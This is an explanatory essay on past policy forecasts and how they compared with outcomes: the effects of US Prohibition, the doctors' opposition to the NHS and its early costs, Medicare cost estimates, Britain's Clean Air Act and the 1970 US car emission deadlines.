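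In *The Economic Aspects of Prohibition* (1932), the economist Clark Warburton estimated drinking separately from illegal production, death rates and arrests. According to the Cato Institute, he found that the amount of alcohol people bought may have fallen by 20 per cent between 1911–14 and 1927–30. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), Miron and Zwiebel used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime to estimate that drinking fell at first to about 30 per cent of its earlier level, then recovered to 60 or 70 per cent within several years.

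Both studies found far more drinking than the ban's supporters claimed. According to *Sixth Birthday of “Dry” America*, the Anti-Saloon League's lawyer, Wayne Wheeler, said in January 1926 that consumption was only a tenth of its level before the ban. In 1930 Fisher still put it at 10 to 15 per cent of that level.

Legal sales after repeal suggest a larger fall in drinking than Warburton found. Jacks and colleagues report that consumption per person in 1934 was 37 per cent of its 1910 peak and did not pass that peak until the 1970s. Miron and Zwiebel, however, found almost no change in drinking at repeal. Both results could be roughly right if many people were still buying from bootleggers in 1934, since tax records would miss those sales. The Depression had also left people with less money for drink.

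These figures compare drinking before and after the ban but do not isolate the ban's effect. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, tried to isolate it and concluded that the effect was modest and that the ban might even have increased drinking. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, later found that the national ban reduced cirrhosis deaths by about 10 to 20 per cent, while earlier state bans had done very little. Prohibition most likely cut drinking sharply at first and moderately later. It did not produce an abstinent generation, although 42 per cent of Americans told pollsters in 1939 that they did not drink.

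### Poisoned liquor and lasting health

Bootleggers often redistilled industrial alcohol, and in the mid-1920s federal authorities ordered manufacturers to add large amounts of methanol, a poison that is nearly impossible to remove. Jacks and colleagues compared cities that allowed alcohol sales again after 1933 with cities that stayed dry. When a city allowed sales, deaths from accidents other than car crashes fell by 11.6 per cent, or about 3,277 deaths a year across the cities. The economists attribute this to fewer poisonings, although the category includes other accidents. They had found earlier that infant deaths rose by 2.4 per 1,000 births in counties that allowed sales. They judge that repeal probably made public health worse overall, which is consistent with the general claim Prohibition's supporters made about health, even though the ban led to many poisonings.

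The ban may also have had benefits that nobody could have predicted in 1917. Jacks, Pendakur and colleagues (2023), in *Later-Life Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, studied people born between 1930 and 1941. Those born after their state allowed alcohol had death rates 3.3 per cent higher between 1990 and 2004. They died more often of heart disease and stroke but not of car accidents, and people who were already young children when their state changed its law showed no similar increase. These findings are consistent with alcohol causing harm before birth. However, the main comparison is with only three states that stayed dry throughout (Kansas, Mississippi and Oklahoma), so anything else unusual about those states could distort the result.

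### Murder

Supporters of Prohibition expected less crime because fewer people would be drunk, while opponents expected contempt for the law. Both could be right about homicide, because a ban can prevent drunken fights but also lead criminals to fight over the illegal market.

*Violence and the U.S. Prohibition of Drugs and Alcohol* (Miron, 1999) found that stricter enforcement coincided with more homicides over much of the twentieth century, and argued that enforcement caused the increase. But the study covers drugs as well as alcohol, and many other things that affect homicide changed over so long a period. *Murder and the black market* (Livingston, 2016) looked at cities between 1911 and 1929 that came under state alcohol bans most of their residents had not wanted. Homicides fell as soon as enforcement began, but after three years the bans had no measurable effect.

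*The American Temperance Movement and Market-Based Violence* (Owens 2014) found that homicide became more concentrated among people in their twenties, as would happen if drunken violence fell while violence between traffickers rose. This offers little evidence of the large fall in violent crime that supporters promised, and it is still uncertain whether Prohibition raised the total number of murders. Opponents' predictions about ordinary lawbreaking were better supported, since millions of people bought illegal drink.

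### Why repeal surprised the experts

In 1928 Fisher wrote that no amendment to legalize even beer and light wine "can be passed". In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard of Texas, who had helped to write the Eighteenth Amendment, said that its repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars "with the Washington Monument tied to its tail". Time's *Humming Bird to Mars* repeated the remark in 1933, when Texas, including Sheppard's home town, voted for repeal despite his 48 speeches against it. The country completed repeal on 5 December of that year.

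Sheppard had good reasons to think repeal unlikely. Any thirteen of the 48 states could block it, and in 1928 voters had chosen Herbert Hoover, who supported Prohibition, over an opponent of the ban. The country had never repealed an amendment, but it had adopted only nineteen, too few to show that repeal was impossible. Sheppard's forecast also assumed that public support would last.

Blocker argues that the Depression turned voters against Prohibition, because people who had dismissed complaints about crime and federal power in the 1920s now wanted the jobs and tax revenue that a legal alcohol industry would bring. Supporters had spent years linking Prohibition to prosperity, so the slump weakened their case. García-Jimeno (2011), in *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*, gives more weight to experience, arguing that people adopted the ban with optimistic beliefs about the cost of enforcing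 it and changed their minds as they saw the results. The two explanations are compatible, but the timing favours Blocker, since evasion had been obvious for years before voters turned against the ban.

Fisher had also predicted that the evils of Prohibition would fade within a few years while its benefits continued. He pointed out that it took from 1807 to 1871 to suppress the African slave trade effectively. Prohibition was repealed too soon to test his forecast.

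## Britain's National Health Service

Unlike Prohibition, Britain's National Health Service (NHS) has lasted. It opened on 5 July 1948 and offered everyone medical care without charge, mostly at the taxpayer's expense. Doctors' leaders had predicted that too few doctors would work in it for it to open on time. It did open on time, and nearly all general practitioners (GPs) joined, but only after the government changed its plans for paying them. Officials' forecasts of the cost were far too low. William Beveridge, whose 1942 report had called for a national health service, assumed that better health would stop its cost from growing. The cost hardly grew for a few years, for reasons other than better health, but it has grown greatly since then.

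Before 1948, national insurance paid for workers to see a GP but did not cover their wives and families, according to the Nuffield Trust. Charities ran some hospitals, known as voluntary hospitals, and local councils ran the rest. The National Health Service Act of 1946 brought nearly all of them into state ownership and invited GPs to treat the whole population under contract. GPs could refuse, and Aneurin Bevan, the Labour Minister of Health, could not run the service without them.

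### Whether the doctors would join

In January 1948 the British Medical Association, the doctors' main organization, recommended that its members reject the Act, and in February it polled them. The Gisborne Herald's *New Plebiscite* (1948) reports 40,814 votes against the Act and 4,735 for it. According to The Spectator's *After the Plebiscite* (1948), 82 per cent of the doctors on the register voted, and only 4,084 were in favour of accepting service. The scheme needed at least 17,000 GPs. The magazine thought the Act would not work unless relations between Bevan and the doctors changed radically.

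Guy Dain, the chairman of the BMA's council, said that the service "will not and cannot be there on 5th July" or at any date near it. The quotation comes from *Feasible Socialism*, by the Socialist Health Association, which campaigns for the NHS and gives no reference for it. But it is consistent with a report in the Northern Advocate's *Health* (1948) that 400 BMA delegates agreed unanimously in March to stay out of the service unless Bevan accepted some changes.

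Bevan predicted the opposite. In a Commons debate on 9 February, recorded in Hansard, he said that the BMA had misled its members about the Act, and that "their forces will disperse" when the members learned the facts. He added that the BMA had quarrelled with every Minister of Health, whether Liberal, Conservative or Labour. If so, its hostility was weak evidence against this particular scheme. R. A. Butler, replying for the Conservatives, thought the service was "in grave danger" and blamed Bevan.

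The doctors mainly feared that the government would turn them into salaried civil servants. Bevan planned to pay each GP a fixed £300 a year plus a fee for every patient on his list, and many doctors saw the £300 as the first step toward a full salary. During the February debate, an MP named Lipson suggested making the £300 optional. Bevan objected that he would then have to run two scales of patient fees at once, which would be "extremely complicated".

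Two months later, in a statement of 7 April that is also in Hansard, he offered just that. New GPs would receive the £300 for three years and could then give it up in return for higher fees per patient. Established doctors could choose either system. He also promised that no minister could introduce a full-time salaried service without a new Act of Parliament, an idea he took from the Royal College of Physicians. He did not give doctors back the right to buy and sell their practices.

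The BMA then held another ballot in May. In February, 88 per cent had opposed serving under the Act, but now only 52 per cent did, by 13,891 votes to 12,799. GPs voted 9,588 against and 8,639 for, according to The Spectator's *The Doctors Decide* (1948). The BMA had promised to advise refusal only if 13,000 GPs voted against serving, so it now advised doctors to co-operate.

Bevan later told the Commons that 18,165 GPs were on the list when the service opened, more than his ministry had estimated (Hansard for March 1949). Only 8,639 GPs had voted to serve, so more than half of those who joined had voted against serving or had not voted. By the end of January 1949, only 497 had withdrawn, and 602 others had joined, according to Hansard.

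The votes were a poor guide to what doctors would do because refusing to join would cost them much more than voting to refuse. The old insurance scheme was due to end on 5 July. The Nuffield Trust says a GP with 1,000 insured patients typically earned £400 or £500 a year from them. If he stayed out of the NHS and a nearby doctor joined, his patients could see that doctor without paying. He would also lose his compensation for no longer being able to sell his practice, according to a February news report, *Doctors Out To Boycott Health Scheme*. Refusing made sense only if most other GPs refused too, which is presumably why the BMA set a threshold.

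### A failed forecast or a successful threat

Dain's statement was wrong, since it was unconditional and the service opened on the appointed day. The delegates' resolution in March set a condition, which Bevan partly met, so it is unknown whether the doctors would otherwise have stayed out. The resolution was a bargaining position, like the car makers' warnings about clean air, and it partly succeeded.

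Paul Corrigan draws a different lesson in *Just what was the BMA opposing in 1948?* He notes that over 90 per cent of doctors rejected the service in February and over 90 per cent of GPs joined in July, and concludes that the BMA's apparent intransigence is feeble if politicians challenge it. But Bevan did challenge the BMA in February, and the doctors voted against the Act by nearly nine to one. The large shift came after he made concessions in April. *Fifty years ago* (1998) reprints a comment from the BMA's own journal, which said at the time that the concessions had persuaded many doctors to change their minds. The journal had a reason to present the outcome as a success for the BMA, but The Spectator, which had no such reason, also thought the concessions had "clearly made all the difference".

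Bevan's reversal is stronger evidence that the threat worked. He dismissed the optional £300 as impractical before the ballot and adopted it afterwards. Charles Hill, then the BMA's secretary, later listed what the doctors had won, beginning with "No full-time salaried service for GPs". Hill was one of six doctors the British Medical Journal interviewed for *Thirty years ago* (1978).

Corrigan may still be right that the doctors would have given in anyway. Even after the concessions, most GPs who voted opposed serving, yet nearly all of them joined within weeks. Many of those who voted no in February might have done the same. But Bevan could not count on that, and a service with half of the roughly 17,000 GPs he needed would have been in serious trouble.

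Bevan's forecast was better than Dain's. The service started when Bevan said it would, and the opposition dispersed. But he had expected this to happen once people knew the facts about the Act, and it happened only after he agreed to change the Act.

### The first estimates of the cost

The doctors' leaders said little about what the service would cost the country. Hill recalled thirty years later that they had estimated the cost at about £150 million a year and had underestimated how much public demand would grow. Their estimate was close to the government's.

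The wartime coalition government's first estimate, in a 1944 White Paper, put the yearly cost for England and Wales at £132 million. The estimate that accompanied Bevan's 1946 bill was £152 million. *Dangerous Yardstick?* (Cutler, 2003) uses the official archives to trace the origins of these figures. Of the extra £20 million, officials added £8 million for pensions and compensation, which the White Paper had left out, and £7 million to replace the donations that voluntary hospitals would lose once the state owned them. Neither addition reflected new thinking about demand, and together they left an increase of only £5 million.

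The NHS overspent its estimate by 39 per cent in its first financial year and by 27.5 per cent in its second. These percentages understate the original error, because the government had already raised its estimates before each year began. In 1946 officials had expected the service to cost £174 million a year in Great Britain, but by 1949–50 it was costing about £450 million.

Part of the difference was inflation. When an MP asked in April 1948 why the estimate had risen so much since 1944, Bevan replied that officials had based the earlier figure on pre-war services and 1943 prices and wages (Hansard). That accounts for some of the increase, but prices had not risen nearly enough to explain the errors in individual services. Cutler's figures for England and Wales convert the first nine months of spending to a yearly rate.

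| Service | Yearly cost expected in 1944 | Yearly rate in 1948–49 | Actual cost as a multiple of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | £87 million | £193 million | 2.2 |
| Dentistry | £10 million | £29 million | 2.9 |
| Drugs | £6 million | £26 million | 4.3 |
| Eye care | £1 million | £19.9 million | 19.9 |

The hospital forecast includes the £7 million that officials expected from donations. The Spectator's *Health and Finance* (1949) called the dental and eye-care figures "particularly flagrant", and they were, relative to the forecasts. But these four services together exceeded the forecast by £164 million, and hospitals accounted for £106 million of that, or nearly two-thirds.

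### Spectacles

Officials estimated the cost of eye care by scaling up its cost under the old insurance scheme. About 11.8 million people had been entitled to eye care under that scheme, at a cost to public funds of £630,000 a year. The new service would cover 46 million people, 3.9 times as many. Increasing the cost in proportion gives about £2.46 million a year, but the officials estimated £2 million.

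This sum assumes that newly covered people would seek eye care as often as the insured had, and that each visit would cost the same. The officials also expected patients to pay half the price of their spectacles, so they put the full cost of the service at £4 million and the public share at £2 million. In 1943 they cut the public share again, to £1 million. No document explains this cut, but Cutler thinks they were planning a limited service until the country had more people qualified to provide it.

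Parliament instead created a service that was free and open to all, and it cost about twenty times the forecast. Dropping the charge accounts for a factor of two, and dropping the limits on the service accounts for another factor of two. The remaining factor of five is forecasting error, because the officials' full cost estimate of £4 million assumed neither the charge nor the later cut. Far more people wanted spectacles than the insurance records suggested.

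The officials could have predicted the demand for spectacles. Before 1948 most people bought theirs without a sight test, from Woolworth's for sixpence, from pedlars, or second-hand from market stalls. Many would want better ones once the state was paying.

A backlog can badly mislead a forecaster. Suppose 1,000 people in a town need spectacles and a pair lasts five years. If everyone had them, the town would need 200 pairs a year, but only 250 people can afford them, so the optician sells 50. When spectacles become free, the other 750 people all come in the first year, and he supplies 800 pairs. A forecast based on the old sales would be 50 pairs a year and one based on the first year of the free service would be 800, both far from the long-run average of 200.

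By the Socialist Health Association's account, Conservatives warned that demand would be infinite if care were free. But a committee under the economist Claude Guillebaud, which the government appointed in 1953 to look for ways of controlling the service's cost, found that demand for dentistry was already falling before ministers introduced charges in 1951 and 1952. *The Guillebaud Report* (1956) attributed this to dentists having dealt with most of the accumulated need. The committee thought demand for spectacles would also have fallen somewhat without charges.

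### Teeth and medicines

The officials had begun with a better method for dentistry. In July 1942 they assumed that 20 per cent of adults would see a dentist each year, about three times the rate under national insurance. From this they estimated a full cost of £30 million, of which patients would pay £10 million through charges for dentures. The actual cost in the first year was £29 million.

This first estimate was close partly by luck, since it covered only adults and used wartime prices. It was still much better than the £10 million published in the White Paper. Officials had cut the public share from £20 million to £10 million by September 1943, probably because ministers had decided to concentrate on mothers and young people at a time when Britain had only about 12,000 practising dentists. In November 1944 another official committee recommended a dental service for everyone, which removed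 the reason for the cut. But the 1946 estimate for GPs, drugs, dentistry and eye care combined was only £4 million higher than the one in the White Paper, so officials cannot have restored the £10 million they had cut.

The Ministry of Health also misjudged what dentists would earn. It paid them for each treatment, and because dentists were scarce they had plenty of work. The King's Fund, a health charity, quotes the ministry's admission in 1949 that some were earning "very much higher" sums than it had foreseen. Early that year the ministry imposed an emergency check on dentists earning more than £4,800. Cutting dentists' rates of pay later saved more money on dentistry than charging patients did.

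The error for drugs had a different cause. No record shows how officials reached £6 million, but Cutler suggests that they again scaled up figures from the insurance scheme. In 1938 the scheme covered 18.9 million people in England and Wales, and their medicines cost £2.4 million. At the same cost per person, medicines for the whole population would have cost about £5.3 million.

The same method comes fairly close on the number of prescriptions. It predicts 149 million a year, and doctors wrote them at a rate of 189 million. Much of the extra demand probably came from women. The old scheme had covered 63 per cent of men but only 29 per cent of women, and in 1948 women over 65 consulted doctors 25 per cent more often than insured women of that age had in 1946. Evidence of untreated illness among working-class women was available before the war, so officials could have allowed for this demand.

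The price of each prescription mattered much more. The average roughly quadrupled, from 8d in 1938 to 2s 9d in 1948–49, as doctors began to prescribe new and expensive drugs. It would be harsh to blame an official in 1943 for not foreseeing this, but the average had already nearly tripled from its pre-war level by the time the insurance scheme ended, so much of the rise came before the NHS began.

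### A critic of the hospital estimate

A. H. T. Robb-Smith, the director of pathology at an Oxford hospital, noticed the largest error in 1944. He worked out the weekly cost of keeping a patient in a general hospital that the White Paper implied. By Cutler's reconstruction, it was £3 7s. The government had promised everybody the best available treatment, but in 1938 the cheapest of the London teaching hospitals had spent £4 10s a week on each patient, and Guy's had spent more than £6. The White Paper also included no specific sum for paying consultants, who had worked without a salary in voluntary hospitals. Robb-Smith estimated that they and their assistants would cost £21 million a year.

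Robb-Smith's own estimate for general hospitals was £79.5 million, compared with about £54 million in the White Paper. Even this was probably too low, since adding the difference to the officials' figure for all hospitals gives about £113 million, and the actual cost was £193 million. He had found real flaws in the White Paper's estimate but missed others, and he could not have known how far wages and prices would rise.

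He also made a political forecast, and this one was entirely right. In March 1944 he warned the Minister of Health, Henry Willink, that after publishing such a low figure the government might struggle to persuade Parliament to accept a much larger one. Willink's private secretary replied that the figures were only meant to suggest what the service might cost, not how much the government was prepared to spend.

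The government soon began to judge the health service's actual spending against its early, bad forecasts. In 1949 an adviser to Herbert Morrison, a senior minister who had opposed Bevan's plan for the hospitals, complained that the service would cost more than twice the £152 million that the public had been told to expect. The next year another adviser proposed cutting Bevan's request for 1950–51 from £393 million to £300 million. He argued that £300 million was still well over double the 1946 estimate of £126 million, which was net of income such as insurance contributions. In February 1957 the Treasury was still using the 1946 figures to argue that the cost was out of control. Cutler argues that using the forecasts in this way helped to justify a decade of tight spending.

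### Beveridge's level line

Beveridge's 1942 report planned a system of pensions and benefits alongside the health service. In *The social security budget* from that report, he estimated that health care would cost £170 million a year in both 1945 and 1965. He kept the figure the same because he expected the service's development over those twenty years to reduce the number of people needing treatment. He called it "a very rough estimate".

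The Guillebaud Committee's findings seem at first to support him. The net running cost of the NHS in England and Wales rose from £371.5 million in 1949–50 to £430.5 million in 1953–54, but fell from 3¾ to 3¼ per cent of national output. The share fell because national output, measured in money, grew by about a third while the cost of the NHS grew by only 16 per cent. Most of the increase in cost was due to inflation. At constant prices the cost rose by only £11 million, and after allowing for changes in the size and age of the population, it did not rise at all.

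Beveridge had expected the cost to stay level because fewer people would be ill, but this had not happened. Hospitals were using more staff and supplies each year. Spending on dentistry and eye care had fallen by £37 million as the backlog cleared, dentists' pay fell and patients began to pay charges, but these savings could happen only once. The government was also putting off building work, investing in hospitals at about a third of the pre-war rate in real terms, although about 45 per cent of them dated from before 1891.

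The Committee rejected Beveridge's idea that a health service would limit demand by improving the nation's health, calling it, at least for the present, "an illusion". New medical knowledge adds to the number and expense of treatments. It also keeps people alive long enough to develop slower diseases, and the public comes to expect better care. The Committee did not expect an ageing population to be the main problem. It reported calculations that changes in the population's age and size would together add only about 8 per cent to the cost by 1971–72.

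Better health did remove some costs. Tuberculosis hospitals in England and Wales had 32,600 beds when the NHS began, according to the Nuffield Trust, and drugs and vaccination later made most of them unnecessary. Beveridge correctly predicted such savings, but he did not allow for all the new treatments that the NHS would spend the money on.

Real spending on the NHS rose by about 20 per cent over the 1950s, even though ministers tried to restrain it. Total British health spending, including private care, was 5.5 per cent of national output in 1975 and 6.1 per cent in 1987, according to the Socialist Health Association. By the early 2020s it was around 11 per cent. The Guillebaud Committee's 3¼ per cent covered only the net running cost of the NHS, so the later figures are not strictly comparable, but no adjustment for that would eliminate the rise.

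The growth does not confirm some opponents' prediction that free care would lead to ruin. In the association's table of 22 rich countries for 1987, only Denmark, Spain and Greece spent a smaller share of output on health than Britain. The association concludes that free public care is cheaper to provide. Another, less flattering explanation is that the Treasury decides how much the NHS can spend and patients have to wait. Solomon Wand, who had negotiated for the BMA in 1948, complained thirty years later of "far too many long delays" in certain specialties.

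### The American forecast for Medicare

In 1965 the US Congress created Medicare, which provides public health insurance mainly for people over 65. Government actuaries forecast that its hospital insurance would pay $8.8 billion in 1990. It paid $65.7 billion, about seven and a half times as much, according to *Estimated and Actual Benefit Payments for Medicare Hospital Insurance (Part A) Program*. The Heritage Foundation's *Health Care Debate Talking Points #2* used a similar comparison in 1994 to argue that Congress should distrust the cost estimates for a new health reform.

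That comparison exaggerates the error. Consumer prices roughly quadrupled between 1965 and 1990, so the payments in 1990 were worth about $16 billion in 1965 dollars, a little under twice the forecast. This adjustment overcorrects, because the actuaries had already allowed for some growth in wages and hospital costs. But Congress extended the programme in 1972 to disabled people, who made up about 3 million of the 33 million people covered in 1990 (Social Security Administration).

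In *Original vs. actual results*, Medicare's chief actuary, King (1994), agreed with an earlier analysis that the fair measure is the share of taxed wages needed to pay for the programme. Bob Rosenblatt, a journalist who has reconstructed the debate of 1965, says that the bill planned for the payroll tax to rise to 0.80 per cent. By 1990 workers and their employers were each paying 1.45 per cent. This also suggests that the programme cost a little under twice what its designers expected, but the comparison understates the error because Congress had also raised the limit on taxable wages. King adds that later changes to the law do not explain the error, because by 1990 the cuts Congress had made since 1980 were saving much more than the additions of 1972 were costing.

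The actuaries' main mistake was to assume that hospital costs would rise no faster than wages after 1971. In August 1964, H. Lewis Reitz, an insurance executive, told a Senate committee that hospital costs had been rising faster than wages for years and would continue to do so. His industry opposed a forerunner of Medicare and had an interest in making it look expensive. He was right, and senators could have checked his claim about the past against existing figures.

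Public health programmes do not always cost more than the official forecast. In 1972 a US senator proposed without warning that Medicare should cover people of any age with kidney failure, and two government actuaries estimated the cost in less than three days. Supporters of the plan accused them of exaggerating it for political reasons. The actuaries forecast $481 million for 1980, and the actual cost was $488 million. Their method gave $2.3 billion for 1990, but the actual cost was $1.9 billion, partly because Congress had cut payments for treatment.

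## Clean air laws in Britain and the United States

Forecasts about clean air laws erred in both directions, unlike those for the National Health Service and Medicare, whose costs officials badly underestimated. Britain's Clean Air Act of 1956 took at least ten years longer to carry out than its planners expected, and converting each home cost far more. American carmakers said in 1970 that they could not cut exhaust pollutants by 90 per cent in five years. They were roughly right about the date, but by the end of 1976 a Swedish firm was selling a car that met the full standard. The law Congress passed in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations cost less than forecasters had expected, but officials overstated the saving when they later claimed it had cost only a tenth as much.

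### Britain's home fires

For five days in December 1952, a smog of fog and coal smoke covered London. It killed about 4,000 people by the official count, and probably around 12,000 according to more recent research. The historian Stephen Mosley recounts in *Clearing the air* that ministers first treated the smog as a natural disaster. They appointed a committee of inquiry under the industrialist Sir Hugh Beaver only in July 1953, under public pressure. Older smoke laws imposed tiny fines and did not cover home fires, which produced about half the smoke in city air. In November 1954 the Beaver Committee proposed smoke control areas, in which households would have to burn coke or another smokeless fuel. It estimated that polluted air was costing the country £250 million a year.

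The committee aimed to cut smoke in all heavily populated areas by about 80 per cent within ten to fifteen years, according to a summary by the Medical Officer of Health for Wembley (1954). This forecast depended on the authorities carrying out a continuous programme "urgently and insistently".

The government accepted the longer period. William Deedes, the junior minister who introduced the bill in November 1955, said that smokeless fuel would eventually have to replace about 19 million tons of house coal in the "black areas", the most polluted parts of the country. According to Hansard (1955), he believed this could happen gradually over fifteen years. He admitted that progress would depend on developments in the fuel industry and on whether councils and the public were willing to co-operate. When he described the smokeless zones, members for Stoke and Sheffield interrupted to ask how their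 cities could have them.

Others had already doubted that there would be enough fuel. In January 1955 The Spectator (1955) pointed out that the minister responsible had said nothing about supplies, although householders were complaining that they could not get smokeless fuel from their coal merchants. Opening a Lords debate on the report the next month, Lord Macdonald called fuel supply the crux of the question. He had heard pessimistic forecasts from people connected with the National Coal Board and more recent ones that he thought "far too optimistic", according to Hansard.

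The 1956 Act allowed councils to create smokeless zones but did not require them to. In 1959 the government asked about 325 councils in the black areas to draw up programmes, but by 1970 only twelve had completed them. Another smog in December 1962 killed about 700 people in London, and The Times complained of an "atmosphere of lethargy". Parliament had to pass a second Act in 1968 to make reluctant councils produce plans.

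Counting from the committee's report, the programme should have finished between 1964 and 1969. Smokeless zones covered three-quarters of London by 1970 and all of it by 1980. Greater Manchester finished in 1990, with the mining town of Wigan last. These dates show how far the zones had spread, but the committee's target was for the amount of smoke. A city could get rid of most of its smoke before the council declared the last zone, so London may have come nearer to the target than 1980 suggests. The black areas as a whole are much less likely to have met it on time, since only twelve of their councils had finished.

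The committee had also expected converting a home to cost about £10, but by 1970 the average was £70. General inflation alone would have raised the cost to only about £17. Much of the remaining increase came from people buying more expensive equipment. The estimate was for simple changes that let a fireplace burn coke, but from 1964 the government also gave grants for gas and electric heaters.

Central government paid 40 per cent of the bill, and the council and the householder normally paid 30 per cent each. At those rates, converting 10,000 homes would have cost a council £30,000 at the committee's price but £210,000 at the 1970 average. The council also had to send someone to each home at least twice to approve and inspect the work. Mosley says that many councils in the Midlands and the north struggled with these costs.

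### Coke and natural gas

The plan relied heavily on coke. Gasworks made "town gas" by heating coal in closed vessels, and the coke left behind burned with little smoke. It suited families who wanted to keep an open fire, and it cost less than heating a room with gas or electricity. But supplies of coke and of manufactured smokeless briquettes did not keep up with the new zones.

In 1965, explorers found large fields of natural gas under the North Sea. The gas industry began to replace town gas with natural gas, and coke production fell as gasworks closed. By 1970 the coke shortage was so bad that the authorities had to suspend some smoke control orders, which gave reluctant councils another excuse to wait. Many households that had converted their fireplaces to coke had to convert again, usually to gas. Gerald Nabarro, the Conservative MP whose private bill had pushed the government into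 legislating, complained that ministers should have foreseen the problem.

In 1955, ministers could not have known about the North Sea fields. But The Spectator and Lord Macdonald had correctly identified fuel supply as the plan's weak point, without needing to know what would go wrong with it.

Natural gas delayed the programme for a while but later brought about much of the smoke reduction the programme was meant to achieve, because gas burns without smoke and many people would have switched to it without any law. Pollution Solutions Online's *The History of UK Air Pollution* also mentions taller chimneys, which released smoke higher up, and the decline of heavy industry. London's fogs had already become less frequent in the 1890s, long before Parliament tried to control home fires.

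The Act probably mattered more in London than in northern mining towns, where it seems to have achieved little by itself. Miners received free coal as part of their pay, and the air in those towns began to clear only when the pits closed in the 1970s and 1980s. Smoke control areas covered most of London by 1970, before the gas industry had finished converting the country's homes to natural gas. But London was also richer, so more of its residents could have afforded cleaner heating even without the Act.

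Where the Act worked, its main effect may have been to reduce smoke sooner. Suppose a hypothetical town produced 1,000 tons of smoke a year in 1956. With the Act, its annual smoke falls steadily to 200 tons by 1976. Without the Act, it stays at 1,000 tons until 1966, then falls steadily to 200 tons by 1976 as natural gas replaces coal. A comparison of the 1976 figures alone would suggest that the Act made no difference. But over the twenty years the town would have produced about 12,000 tons of smoke with the Act and 16,000 without it, so its residents would have breathed a quarter less. Nobody has a reliable figure of this kind for Britain, because it depends on how quickly people would have given up coal by choice.

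Deedes predicted one failure. He told the Commons that sulphur gases were perhaps the most harmful pollution of all, but that legislation could not cure the problem "in the present stage of technical knowledge". The American laws of 1970 and 1990 dealt with gaps in technical knowledge in opposite ways. In 1970 Congress set a limit that no manufacturer knew how to meet, and in 1990 it let companies find the cheapest method.

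### Exhaust fumes and the 1975 deadline

The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave carmakers until the 1975 model year to cut new cars' emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide to 90 per cent below the levels of 1970 models. They had another year to make a similar cut in nitrogen oxides. Each car had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles.

That September, Edward Cole, the president of General Motors, wrote to the bill's main sponsor, Senator Edmund Muskie, that meeting the limits "simply is not technologically possible within the time frame required". The Congressional Record's *National Air Quality Standards Act of 1970* (1970) includes the full letter, which another senator had printed because he thought Muskie had quoted it out of context. Some laboratory cars had achieved very low emissions, but Cole said that building millions of cars that would do so for years in the hands of ordinary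 drivers was a very different task.

Cole's letter was more careful than Lee Iacocca's warning that the bill could stop car production. Cole tied his claim to a date and said what General Motors thought it could do instead. The company expected to meet a milder standard that the government had already proposed for 1975, which would have cut hydrocarbons by 95 per cent and carbon monoxide by 86 per cent compared with cars that had no controls. By Cole's figures, the bill required cuts of 98 and 97.5 per cent, so the proposed standard would have allowed more than five times as much carbon monoxide as the bill.

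Legislators had some reason to doubt the car companies. In March 1964 the companies had told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. In June the state certified four devices as practical, three of them catalytic converters from independent firms. In August the car companies announced that they could fit their own devices to 1966 models, a year earlier than they had said was possible. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a report for the US Department of Transportation, describes these events.

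By 1972 General Motors had more evidence for its doubts. Ernest Starkman, its vice president for environmental activities, described the company's tests to senators that March (U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works, *Implementation of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970*, 1972). The company had run 380 experimental cars for a total of 2.4 million miles and examined more than 600 catalysts, the materials that make a converter work. Individual test cars could meet the 1975 limits when they had run less than 500 miles, but none of the few systems it had run for 50,000 miles had stayed within the limits for the whole distance. The catalysts that worked best at first tended to wear out fastest, and some failed within 5,000 miles. Starkman said the company needed more than the 22 months left before final testing, and it had asked for another year.

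Engelhard, which made catalysts, was more optimistic. It had tested a converter that met the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles and saw no reason it would not last 50,000. Ford, its partner in developing the device, objected that Engelhard had used lead-free petrol and a special oil that drivers would not be able to buy in 1975. Lead was a serious problem because it poisons catalysts. Engelhard wanted to sell converters and the carmakers wanted more time, so each side's forecast served its own interests. They also disagreed partly about whether to assume that the fuel on sale would stay the same. The government soon required petrol stations to sell unleaded petrol, which made converters practical on ordinary cars.

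### Delays and a Swedish car

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused the extra year in 1972, but a court ordered it to reconsider. In 1973 the agency postponed the 1975 limits and set less strict ones in their place. Further postponements followed, and in 1977 Congress rewrote the timetable. The table shows the national limits in grams per mile.

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
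|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 models | 4.1 | 34 | No limit |
| Original limit and model year | 0.41 (1975) | 3.4 (1975) | 0.4 (1976) |
| Limit that applied in 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Limit that applied in 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4, with exceptions | 1.0 |

Most new cars sold in the United States in the 1975 model year had catalytic converters. A General Motors vice president had warned that production might stop under stricter rules than those that took effect. Under the easier rules, the company fitted converters in large numbers that year and kept its factories running.

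Those first converters used oxygen to turn hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide into harmless gases. They did not treat nitrogen oxides, which must have oxygen removed instead. A three-way converter does both, but it works well only when the engine receives about 14.5 parts of air to one part of fuel. A sensor therefore measures the oxygen in the exhaust, and the system keeps adjusting the fuel to hold that ratio.

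Early in 1975 General Motors' vice president for environmental affairs called the three-way converter "a theoretical possibility". In late 1976 Volvo put it on some cars in California. In official tests, one of these cars met the original 1976 limits for all three pollutants, the strictest Congress had set. Volvo had been one of the five firms that asked for more time in 1972. Dexter explains that rising Swedish wages and a stronger krona were hurting its American sales, and that it turned to new technology to protect those sales. He thinks that without foreign competitors, the industry might never have shown that the system was practical, and the government might have weakened the standards.

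The carmakers' forecast about the date was fairly accurate. Volvo succeeded a year after the deadline for the full standard, with a four-cylinder engine, and in 1978 engineers were still adapting the system to the six- and eight-cylinder engines in most American cars. The original limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide took effect nationwide in 1980 and 1981. This was close to the industry's own timetable, since carmakers had agreed at a White House meeting in 1969 to large reductions by 1980.

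But the deadline was never fully tested, because the firms that said they could not meet it successfully lobbied to move it. If the EPA had not moved the deadline, the firms might have met the limits sooner or sold fewer kinds of car. They also probably would not have kept to the 1980 timetable without the 1970 law, since they had not put converters on any mass-produced car before Congress passed it.

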